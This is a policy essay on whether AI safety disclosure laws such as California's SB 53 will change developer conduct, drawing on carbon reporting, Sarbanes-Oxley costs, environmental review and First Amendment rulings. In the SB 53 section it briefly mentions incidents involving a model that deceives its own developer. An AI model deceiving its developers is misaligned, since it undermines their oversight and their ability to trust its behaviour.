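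Companies can also move emissions to other owners. If a law applies only to listed companies, they have a reason to sell dirty factories to private buyers. Downar and colleagues excluded plants that changed hands, which made their comparison cleaner but kept them from detecting such sales. They also couldn't see plants outside Europe, or emissions that a company avoided by shutting its own generator and buying electricity. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* notes that little evidence exists on how disclosure mandates affect supply-chain emissions. Tomar found larger cuts in industries such as cement, where production is hard to move abroad, so relocation is unlikely to explain that study's result.

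Hospitals can improve their published results by changing whom they treat. David Dranove and co-authors (2003) studied report cards in New York and Pennsylvania that published how patients fared after heart surgery. They found that the report cards led surgeons to avoid the sickest patients, whose deaths would damage the surgeons' records. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but patients' health got worse overall, at least in the short run, and the sickest patients suffered most.

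AI developers could respond in similar ways. If a law required public test results only for released models, a developer could keep its most dangerous model for internal use. If the law ranked developers by how often outside testers found serious problems, developers would have a reason to choose lenient testers. A legislature can reduce the first problem by covering internal models too, but addressing the second requires readers to know who ran the tests and how much access the testers had.

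### Cheap success or regulation without a vote

If companies cut emissions because they must publish them, the law has regulated their conduct in the ordinary sense of influencing it. People disagree about whether that is a reason to favor mandatory disclosure or to distrust it.

Supporters of mandatory disclosure consider a modest cut in emissions a good result for a law that requires only information. Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, calls disclosure an often overlooked tool alongside emissions standards, taxes and trading schemes. A factory manager usually knows better than a legislator which emissions cuts are cheapest, and a company with no cheap cuts available may lawfully do nothing. Downar and colleagues found no significant change in British companies' gross margins, the share of sales left after production costs. Reporting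 also gives legislators the facts they need if they later debate a limit on emissions.

Critics can reply that the legislature never decided how large a cut was worth paying for. Congress was considering a price on carbon when the American program began, but the proposal lost support. Companies nevertheless spent money to cut emissions, apparently in part because they feared a law that Congress had not passed. Tomar found that American companies' capital spending rose relative to Canadian companies' by an amount equal to 2.5 per cent of their assets, although the increase did not last. Unlike publicity, an emissions limit would have forced legislators to defend a number and let companies know when they had done enough.

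The critics are right that choosing which figure to publish is a policy decision, and legislators should debate it as one. But neither carbon law made a truthful figure unlawful or let an official reject one for being too high, so companies still made the final decision about their emissions. The effects were also modest, and in Britain they faded within a few years, which a binding limit wouldn't have allowed. These studies are therefore better evidence that disclosure influences companies than that it dictates what they do.

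### Would AI developers respond in the same way?

Downar and colleagues draw on an earlier survey to list what reporting laws need to change conduct. The standards must be precise, and the government must enforce them. The law must make something that affects the value of the business more visible, and managers must be able and willing to improve it. The carbon studies suggest that it also helps if companies can compare themselves with similar companies.

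AI developers still lack a trusted measure of how dangerous a model is, but some narrower facts are easier to count, such as how many days outside testers had with a model or how many employees can copy its weights. Readers could understand these figures without first deciding what makes a model dangerous.

Developers train the same kind of model and face many of the same risks, so they can learn from one another. Even without comparable scores, they could copy a better method if a report described it in enough detail, and this may be more useful than a ranking.

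The audience for disclosures may be the strongest reason to expect them to change what AI developers do. Tomar's results suggest that companies can respond to competitors and legislators without much pressure from customers, which matters because the people most at risk from an AI catastrophe are often not customers. Congress and several states are considering further rules for these companies, so developers have good reason to worry about how legislators will view their answers.

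Disclosure is therefore most likely to change the parts of AI safety that are easy to count, such as the number of days outside testers get, whether or not the testing improves.

Researchers will struggle to find out whether this happens, because California's law applies to the few developers above its computing threshold and leaves no similar group outside it for comparison. They could instead compare practices within companies, for example by checking whether developers improve more on the topics they must report than on those the law leaves out.

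## Cost estimates and outcomes: accounting, environmental review and AI reporting

Officials who introduce a reporting duty often estimate only the cost of writing the report. Companies may also have to pay auditors, defend lawsuits and question their suppliers. In the United States, audits made a reporting law on financial controls expensive, lawsuits did the same for one on environmental harm, and supplier inquiries did so for one on minerals from a war zone.

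### The $91,000 estimate

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess and report on their internal financial controls, the procedures that keep the accounts accurate. For example, a control might prevent the employee who orders goods from approving the payment. An outside auditor must then attest to the managers' assessment by testing the controls and giving an opinion on them.

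In 2003 the SEC estimated that this would take an average company 383 hours and cost $91,000 a year, excluding auditors' fees, according to the magazine CFO. Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance managers, later surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion and found that they had spent an average of $4.36 million, 48 times the SEC's estimate. The companies' own forecasts had also been too low. Accounting Today's *SOX Compliance Cost Estimates Soar 62% Since January* reports that FEI's forecast rose from $1.93 million to $3.14 million during 2004, and iTnews' *No joy as SOX costs more than estimated* puts the final cost 39 per cent above the $3.14 million forecast.

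The comparison with $91,000 makes the SEC's estimate look worse than it was. In *About That $91,000*, the law professor Lee explains that the SEC produced the number to satisfy the Paperwork Reduction Act, which makes agencies count the hours their forms take. The SEC multiplied managers' hours by a wage and left out software, travel and other purchases. It also left out the cost of auditors, reasoning that Congress had imposed the audit requirement directly and that a separate body would write the auditing standard. The surveyed companies were also much larger than average.

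Auditors' fees still make up less than a third of the survey's total. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* divides the total into $1.34 million for companies' own staff and other internal costs, $1.72 million for outside help and technology, and $1.30 million for auditors. Some of the first two amounts probably paid for records that auditors wanted to see, but the surveys don't report that spending separately.

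Another part of the cost came from an older law, which had required companies to maintain adequate controls since 1977. Section 404 only added a duty to report on them. A study by SEC economists (2009) suggests that some companies had neglected the older duty and now had to pay for "deferred maintenance". That money counts as a cost of disclosure only if the companies would otherwise have kept breaking the 1977 law.

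The added cost of AI reporting also depends on what developers already do. Anthropic told California legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other developers already did. If that is true, the law adds little cost. A developer that promised tests in a voluntary framework but never ran them would pay much more, mostly to run those tests.

### How an auditing standard raised the bill

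Section 404 gives little detail on how an auditor should test a company's controls. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created to oversee auditors, supplied the details in 2004 in Auditing Standard No. 2. The standard required auditors to evaluate the managers' own process for checking controls and to perform a "walkthrough" of each major class of transactions. In a walkthrough, the auditor might follow an order for screws from the purchase request through delivery and payment to the entry in the accounts. A large company has many classes of transactions, and auditors had to repeat the walkthrough even where they already knew the process well.

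PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), the release that replaced these rules, acknowledges that costs had been higher than expected and that auditors had sometimes done more than an effective audit needed. Some had done walkthroughs to meet the requirement without achieving its purpose. Under the new standard, auditors had to understand where errors could enter the accounts, but could use a method other than a walkthrough to find out. The Federal Register (2007) lists other changes. Auditors no longer had to evaluate the managers' process, could use what they had learned in earlier years, could rely more on other people's work, and could choose which of a company's sites to test based on risk.

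The revision therefore replaced prescribed steps with objectives. Costs fell afterwards, although experience also made compliance cheaper.

| Figure | What it covers | Average per company |
|---|---|---|
| SEC estimate, 2003 | Managers' hours only | $91,000 |
| FEI survey, first year | Staff, outside help and auditors at 217 large companies | $4.36 million |
| SEC survey, before the 2007 changes | All section 404 costs at companies with auditor attestation | $2.87 million |
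| SEC survey, after the 2007 changes | Same | $2.33 million |

The clearest evidence comes from companies going through their first attestation. According to research that the SEC cites, audit fees for companies that did so from 2004 to 2006 rose by an average of 91 to 114 per cent, depending on the year. For those that did so in 2007, under the new standard, the increase was 54 per cent. These companies had no earlier attestation to learn from, so their own experience can't explain the difference, though auditors had become more practised. However, the SEC's survey found no significant fall in first-time companies' total costs.

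The standard has stayed the same since 2007, but some companies say the work has kept growing. In GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, a member of one company's audit committee said auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million, which the member blamed on the PCAOB's changing demands. PCAOB officials replied that their approach to inspecting auditors had remained consistent. One company's experience can't settle the dispute, but an auditor who fears an inspector's criticism has good reason to do more than the written standard requires.

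Illinois's AI law contains this mechanism because it requires outside audits, and so would the federal FRONTIER Act. California's and New York's laws do not require them. An estimate for Illinois that counted only the hours spent writing reports would repeat the SEC's omission, since the price of an audit depends heavily on what auditors must test. The accounting case also suggests giving some official body the power to simplify an auditing standard quickly. The PCAOB replaced its first standard after three years without a new act of Congress.

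### What the accounting money bought

In the FEI survey, 94 per cent of finance managers said section 404 cost more than it was worth, even though 55 per cent believed it gave investors more confidence. The managers' own departments had to comply with the section, so they had reason to notice the costs more than the benefits.

They still reported improvements. In the SEC survey, 73 per cent thought section 404 had improved their company's controls, 49 per cent thought it had improved the quality of financial reporting, and 48 per cent thought it had helped the company prevent or detect fraud. Most saw no effect on their ability to raise capital. SEC staff also interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other users of company accounts, who generally found the reports useful and thought the auditor's involvement added discipline. Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011) reports that another staff study concluded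 in 2011 that section 404 made financial reporting more reliable. That study found no evidence that the possible savings from relaxing the audit would justify weaker protection for investors.

Congress has nevertheless exempted many smaller companies from attestation. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 4 per cent of exempt "emerging growth" companies had to make material corrections to their accounts each year. The rate was 2.5 per cent at other small exempt companies and 2.7 per cent at mid-sized companies that needed an auditor's attestation. Young companies may make more mistakes for reasons unrelated to audits, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the exemption.

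According to a 2023 study that GAO describes, auditors had warned of bad controls at only 34 per cent of companies that later had to correct their accounts. The other 66 per cent had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public. AI auditors could easily miss more, because their methods are newer than those of accountants and they have fewer hard records to compare, such as bank balances and ledgers.

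### Environmental reports and the lawsuits over them

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), a federal agency must write a detailed statement of a project's environmental effects before taking a major action, such as building a highway or approving a railway. If the agency truthfully reports serious damage, NEPA still allows the project to go ahead, though another law may forbid it.

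Under federal regulations issued in 1978, environmental impact statements were normally supposed to run to fewer than 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality later found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. Statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years, though funding problems, design changes and other permits caused some of the delay. Agencies write full statements for only about 1 per cent of the actions covered by the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

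Much of the length of these statements comes from fear of lawsuits. Opponents of a highway can ask a federal court to find that the agency failed to study noise, a rare salamander or an alternative route. If they win, the judge can send the statement back and may halt construction. An extra chapter takes the agency a few months, while losing in court could delay it by years, so its lawyers will usually prefer to add the chapter. The duty to describe effects thus becomes a duty to describe them well enough to satisfy a judge, and nobody knows in advance how much a judge will require.

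The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), also passed in 1970, has always required more than disclosure. Public agencies must generally adopt feasible measures that would reduce a project's significant harm. In 1972 the state's supreme court ruled that the act covered private projects that need a public permit, which extended it to ordinary housing.

In 2023 an appeals court found the University of California's environmental report on a student housing project in Berkeley inadequate, partly because it had not assessed the noise that student tenants might make. The legislature changed the law that year, and the state's supreme court ruled for the university in 2024.

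NEPA and CEQA have benefits that are hard to count. If an agency moves a road after learning that it would drain a wetland, the avoided damage doesn't appear in any statistics. Residents also learn about a project while they can still object. Legislators have tried to keep these benefits while limiting delays. Congress set page limits and deadlines for NEPA statements in 2023, and California exempted much urban housing from CEQA in 2025.

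### OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI warned California legislators in 2025 that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". Albergotti (2025) reports the warning sympathetically in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, describing CEQA as a seemingly simple requirement that led to long legal battles. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because the bill, SB 53, would apply to it. Anthropic, which supported the bill, also had an interest, because it already published detailed safety documents and would lose little if the law made its rivals do the same.

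SB 53 lacks the features that made CEQA so slow. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for an inadequate safety framework, so a rival or a neighbourhood group can't use the act to challenge one. A developer may also release a model on the day it publishes the required report, without waiting for an agency to approve it or a court to review it. A lawsuit over an omitted risk, like the one in Berkeley, would therefore have to be brought by the attorney general and seek penalties.

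The comparison is more useful as a warning about amending SB 53. If California let any resident sue over a vague framework, and let judges suspend a model while they decided the case, developers would have good reason to write 600-page frameworks. OpenAI's worry also has some support, because courts expanded CEQA through their rulings and SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally. But OpenAI's later support for Illinois's stricter law suggests that it no longer sees such laws as a serious threat to innovation.

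### Questions passed down a supply chain

In 2010 Congress tried to reduce the money that armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo earned from mining. The resulting SEC rule, adopted in 2012, applies to listed companies whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. The rule lets them use Congolese minerals, but they must make a reasonable inquiry into where their minerals came from and investigate further if the source may be Congo or a neighbouring country.

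A phone maker probably doesn't know which mine its tantalum came from. To find out, it asks its capacitor supplier, which asks its powder supplier, which asks a smelter. European climate reporting became unpopular because it passed requests down the supply chain in the same way.

The SEC expected the rule to cost $3 billion to $4 billion at first and $207 million to $609 million a year after that. A survey connected with Tulane University estimated first-year spending at about $710 million, partly because only about 1,300 companies filed reports, whereas the SEC had expected around 6,000 to be affected. Industry groups also developed a common questionnaire, so suppliers didn't have to answer the same question in many formats. The survey covered companies that filed, so it would have missed much of what their suppliers spent. The forecast was still probably too high, so official estimates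 may not always be too low, as the $91,000 figure was.

The law was meant to weaken armed groups, but its benefits were disappointing. Congressional auditors found that about two-thirds of the companies that filed in 2014 could not determine where their minerals came from. Ten years later, the auditors reported that they had found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. Business practices did change, with many companies learning more about their suppliers and more smelters accepting outside checks.

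The American AI laws contain little of this mechanism, but it could enter through models that other companies modify. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, three trade groups complained that SB 53 didn't make clear that a developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified its model. If a court held the original developer responsible for reporting on those versions, the developer would need to ask its customers how they had changed the model and what happened next. Legislators could avoid this with one sentence placing the duty on whoever made the change.

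### Official estimates for AI reporting

The most relevant federal estimate comes from a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 but that never took effect. It would have required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or owning very large computing clusters, to report to the department every quarter on their activities, security and safety tests. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to cover no more than 15 companies. If all 15 reported, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, close to the 383 hours in the SEC's 2003 accounting estimate. At $121 an hour, the rate the SEC used for accounting staff in its 2009 study, each company would have spent about $40,000 a year.

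The similarity is a reason for caution, because both agencies were counting paperwork. An engineer can summarise a test for dangerous biological capabilities in a day, but designing and running it may take a team several weeks. The proposal required companies to report the results of tests they had already run, not to run new ones, so it was reasonable to leave out the cost of testing. The same method would badly understate the cost of a law that required the tests. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025.

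The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that complying with the planned AI Act would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a "high-risk" system that cost about €170,000 to build, such as software for screening job applicants. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later, so this figure can't be used to estimate the total cost for frontier models.

State fiscal analyses estimate what a bill will cost the government rather than developers. An office that receives a dozen reports a year may need only two or three more staff, however much developers spend on writing them. This limits what fiscal analyses of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 could show about the burden on companies. The policy committee's analysis of SB 53 gives no dollar figure for developers either. It quotes the trade groups' objection that the bill would impose "significant costs"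 on responsible developers, but the groups didn't give a figure.

*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over technical requirements but expresses concern about the quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments. If developers must file them even when nothing has changed, officials may receive so many routine documents that they miss the important ones. SB 53 reduces this risk by letting a developer choose another reasonable schedule. Officials could reduce it further by accepting a one-line statement that nothing material has changed.

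### The $600 billion estimate

The largest estimate in the American debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies and wants federal law to displace state AI laws. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that displacing them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of that figure, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure is not an estimate of compliance costs. The calculation assumes that state laws slow adoption, that removing them would speed it up, and that businesses would then become more productive and pay more tax. Broadband Breakfast notes that the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own.

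The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, far more than the handful of laws on frontier developers. A rule about hiring software could plausibly make a small business hesitate to buy it, but it is much less clear why the same business would delay buying a chatbot because the chatbot's developer must publish a safety framework. The $600 billion estimate is therefore almost useless for judging SB 53, even if every assumption behind it is correct.

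### What a compliance team might cost

A rough calculation is more informative than any of these totals. Suppose a developer employs ten people to write its safety framework, release reports and incident reports, at $300,000 each including benefits, and spends another $1 million on outside lawyers and advisers. These numbers are invented and exclude the cost of the safety tests.

| | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $50 billion in revenue |
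|---|---|---|
| The same $4 million team | 0.8% of revenue | 0.008% of revenue |
| A team that costs five times as much | 4% of revenue | 0.04% of revenue |

If both companies need the same team, the smaller one bears a burden 100 times as heavy. But larger companies have more models and more staff to coordinate, so they will spend more. Accounting costs give some idea of how much more. GAO cites a 2023 survey in which companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million internally on Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, while those above $10 billion spent around $1.8 million. Costs rose far more slowly than revenue.

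Audit fees follow the same pattern. Fox News' *Sarbanes Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue under the act, compared with 13 cents for those worth more than $1 billion. The act didn't create the whole gap. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* notes that small companies already paid proportionally more before it passed, and that those not yet filing reports on their controls still paid 79 cents per $100.

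These figures support a revenue threshold, since it spares small companies from costs that are almost as high for them as for large ones. They also suggest that $500 million is high enough to keep the burden of reporting alone modest. A developer with that revenue may spend more than $1 billion a year on research and computing, so the $4 million team would add less than 0.4 per cent to its spending. An outside audit would add to this cost. When listed companies first need an auditor's attestation, their audit fees rise by a median of $219,000, according to GAO, but AI auditors have no settled standard and could charge much more.

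### Three deadlines for one incident

If a developer covered by all three state laws discovers a critical safety incident at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow for reporting it end at 6 p.m. on Monday and include only one working day. California allows 15 days, which include at least ten working days.

If the company pays one engineer and one lawyer $1,000 each per weekend to be on call, that costs $104,000 a year. If it has four incidents a year and each state's form takes 20 hours at $200 an hour, three states' forms cost $48,000 a year, compared with $16,000 for a single shared form. The duplication therefore costs $32,000, which is less than 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Even ten more states with their own forms would add only $160,000 a year.

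California's law alone would create most of the weekend cost, because it requires companies to report imminent danger within 24 hours. A company that can meet the shortest deadline can meet the longer ones at almost no extra cost.

Differing definitions are a more serious problem. If another legislature required companies to report every theft or attempted theft of a model's weights, which California does not, a company's lawyers would have to compare each event with several legal tests while its engineers were trying to contain the damage. States could remove most of this work by agreeing on a common definition and form, and they could still keep their own deadlines.

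## Court rulings on compelled disclosure

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it, and it protects companies too. A disclosure law can therefore be unconstitutional even if it does not regulate a developer's engineering, and LawAI warns that AI transparency laws can face First Amendment challenges. The same limits apply to federal law, because the amendment also binds Congress.

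### How closely judges examine a disclosure law

Judges first decide what kind of speech a law compels, because this determines how strong a justification the state needs. The default test is strict scrutiny, under which the state must have a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. A law fails if something less intrusive would serve that interest, and few laws pass. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial interest and a law that directly advances it without going much further than necessary.

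The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require an advertiser to add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service, if the duty is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

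In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed the *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinic's own and because abortion is a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they were unlicensed. This requirement failed even under *Zauderer*'s lenient test, because California had shown no real deception and centres had to print the notice in their advertisements in as many as 13 languages.

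The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Lower courts have had to decide whether each report is more like a product warning or the clinic notice.

### Minerals, social media posts and children

The SEC's conflict minerals rule required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that financed armed groups in Congo. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down this requirement in 2014, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. Soon afterwards, the full court applied *Zauderer* to country-of-origin labels on meat in a separate case, so the original panel reconsidered its decision. It reached the same result in 2015, by two votes to one.

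The majority limited *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale. It also found that the required phrase implied moral responsibility for a war, making a company "confess blood on its hands", and that the government hadn't shown the phrase would reduce the fighting. The manufacturers had challenged only the phrase under the First Amendment, so the duty to investigate suppliers survived, although it cost companies far more than the phrase did. A trial court entered final judgment on those terms in 2017.

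*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned AB 587, a California law that required large social media platforms to report twice a year whether their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and how they enforced any such rules. A platform could lawfully answer that it had no definition of hate speech. Platforms also had to publish figures on the posts they flagged in each category.

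The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, nevertheless ruled for X in September 2024. It held that what counts as hate speech or disinformation is a matter of contested opinion, and that the law made platforms describe their practices using the state's categories. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirements to report figures as well as those to describe practices. California settled in February 2025, giving up those requirements but keeping the duty to post terms of service.

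*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which required online businesses to assess whether their services could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement likely failed strict scrutiny because it made companies judge which lawful speech was bad for children and act as the state's censors. The court reached this conclusion even though companies would have given the assessments to the attorney general on request, not to the public. It said a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

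The latest ruling, on March 12, 2026, was more favorable to the state. The judges lifted the block on the law as a whole, so the headline of Legal Newsline's *‘By a thread:’ Appeals court mostly blocks CA online kid safety law* is misleading. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, explains that they kept the block on some rules about data and design because phrases such as "material detriment" to a child were too vague to follow. Johnson, who filed a brief supporting the law, reads the decision as a guide to drafting laws that courts will uphold. The duty to assess and reduce harmful content stayed blocked under the 2024 decision.

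### The climate ruling of November 2026

The Ninth Circuit's November 9, 2026 decision in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* is the closest precedent for AI reporting because it distinguishes emissions figures from statements about risk. Business groups had sued over both of California's climate disclosure laws, SB 253 on emissions and SB 261 on climate risk. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

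The trial judge had refused to block either law in August 2025. Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that he applied *Zauderer* to SB 253 because he considered emissions data factual and uncontroversial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025) argues that the figures are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial and don't concern any product or service on offer.

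The appeals court divided SB 253 into two parts and held that scope 1 and 2 disclosures, which cover a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys, are commercial speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that such disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal lower returns. The court applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied. It found California's interests in informing investors and cutting emissions substantial, and it credited studies that found lower emissions under such laws.

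The state also argued that reporting would prevent misleading claims, but the court rejected this for lack of evidence, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). A company that lobbies against climate laws while advertising itself as green isn't necessarily misleading anyone.

The court held that a company's scope 3 figure, which covers the emissions of its suppliers and customers, is not commercial speech because it depends on other people's conduct and is too remote from the company's own business. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement likely failed. Companies would have to rely on suppliers' data or industry averages, and the judges thought neither was accurate enough. California had also submitted no relevant evidence that scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

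For some products, it is hard to separate a company's conduct from other people's. For example, a refrigerator's lifetime electricity use depends heavily on how its manufacturer designs it, even though the customer pays the bill.

SB 261 fared worst and likely fails in its entirety. The court found that it makes companies predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. It also found that the subject is politically contested and that companies must address it within a framework set by the state. According to Morrison Foerster, the judges mentioned regulating emissions directly as one less restrictive alternative.

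Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked all of SB 253. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* summarises his view that emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. This objection is serious because investors might also find a chief executive's political views useful, or almost any other information.

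The ruling decides only which claims are likely to succeed, and the case continues. The trial court must now decide whether SB 253 can stand without scope 3. If it can't, the whole law may fall, though the statute says its provisions are severable. Either side had until November 23 to ask for a rehearing.

### xAI and the training data law

California's AB 2013 is the first AI transparency law to reach the Ninth Circuit. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a summary of their training data. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says the summary must address twelve topics. xAI sued over the law on December 29, 2025.

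*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes xAI's two main claims, that the law compels speech and that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which protects property. These claims are in tension because exact facts about datasets are easier to defend as factual speech but also more valuable to a rival.

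On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he didn't declare it constitutional and found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which exists to defend free speech, supported the law on appeal even though it compels speech. The institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* urged the court to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

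The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's challenge to California's AI disclosure law on November 18. In *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, Dorothy Atkins (2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judges' questions do not always predict their votes. In *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Popular AI (2026) found no decision as of November 28.

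Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 is most at risk because New York and Illinois are in other circuits, where judges may consider a Ninth Circuit opinion but don't have to follow it. As of the end of November 2026, no company appears to have challenged any of the three laws in court. A developer may prefer to wait and raise the First Amendment as a defence if a state sues it.

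### Where judges and policy critics disagree

Judges reviewing a disclosure mandate look mainly at what it requires a company to say, while critics who fear that disclosure will become regulation look at how much it makes the company do. The two groups often reach conflicting conclusions, as the table shows.

| Duty | What it required besides speaking | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Label products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'" | Nothing, since a separate duty covered the investigation | Struck down |
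| Report how a platform defines and polices hate speech | Counting flagged posts | Blocked, then settled |
| Assess online harms to children | Planning how to reduce them | Blocked |
| SB 253, scopes 1 and 2 | Measuring emissions by a set method | Allowed for now |
| SB 253, scope 3 | Collecting or estimating other companies' data | Likely unconstitutional |
| SB 261 climate risk report | Working out possible risks | Likely unconstitutional |
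| AB 2013 training data summary | Compiling facts about datasets | Allowed for now, with an appeal pending |

Evidence that disclosure changes behaviour raises the same conflict. People who distrust reporting duties see it as a sign of regulation by stealth, but in the climate case it helped California, which had to show that its law would achieve something.

Dean Ball, Anthropic and others who distrust fixed metrics would let developers explain their safety work in their own words. The climate ruling gives legislators a reason to require numbers instead. A requirement to report a figure about a company's own operations is easier to defend in court than a requirement to give its views on an uncertain danger, even if the figure costs more to collect.

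Turning a disclosure duty into a metric doesn't always protect it from legal challenge, though. To produce their statistics, the platforms first had to decide which posts were hateful. Developers could raise the same objection to a law that required them to count "dangerous answers". A requirement to report how many days outside testers spent with a model would be much safer, because developers could count the days without deciding what is dangerous.

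### Three clauses of SB 53

No court has ruled on SB 53, so how these cases apply to it is a matter of interpretation.

The incident report form mostly requires facts about the developer's own operations, though explaining why an event qualifies takes some judgment. Because the reports are confidential, they don't inform investors or customers, and a court might not treat them as commercial speech. But the state has a very strong interest in learning about deaths or a model that deceives its own developer, and often only the developer knows about these incidents. The reporting clause could plausibly survive even strict scrutiny.

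**Summaries of risk assessments in transparency reports.** A requirement to disclose test results seems fairly safe from legal challenge, more so than a requirement to disclose the conclusions a developer draws from them. A statement that a model answered 40 of 100 biology questions correctly is factual and describes a product on offer, while "We consider the remaining risk acceptable" is an opinion. The state's case is helped by the fact that a developer summarises only judgments it has already made under its own framework. A challenger could compare misuse to scope 3 emissions, since a terrorist's use of a model is also someone else's conduct. California could reply that the summary concerns what the model can do, which the developer can test itself.

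The requirement to publish a safety framework is the most open to legal challenge because, like SB 261, it makes a company discuss uncertain future harms and how it plans to manage them. Experts and politicians disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and the legislature wrote the definition of catastrophic risk. California can answer that developers choose their own thresholds and describe their own procedures for their own product, and that the numbers in the definition make it less vague than "material detriment". These are good arguments, but a company under SB 261 was also free to describe its own plans.

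If a court applied strict scrutiny to the framework clause, it might suggest, as in the climate case, that California could regulate the danger directly. The state could then replace the duty to describe an approach to testing with an order to test, which developers would find much more intrusive. A narrower ruling could strike down the duty to publish the framework but leave the duty to follow it, so developers would be bound by commitments that the public couldn't read.

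California could lower the legal risk by requiring only a record of the tests a developer ran and what it changed afterwards. But readers couldn't learn from that record what a developer intends to do when a model first becomes dangerous, which is the main reason to read a framework.

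## Reviews of what AI developers have published

Reviewers who have read developers' safety frameworks closely found few clear answers about what a company would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. Their reviews measure only what companies have written, and a company may break the promises in a long, well-organised document, so a high score isn't evidence that a company is safe or that its statements are true. Careful companies may also score poorly because they have written little.

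### What the scores measure

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their general-purpose models. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) presented the first edition, which covered ten companies. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training.

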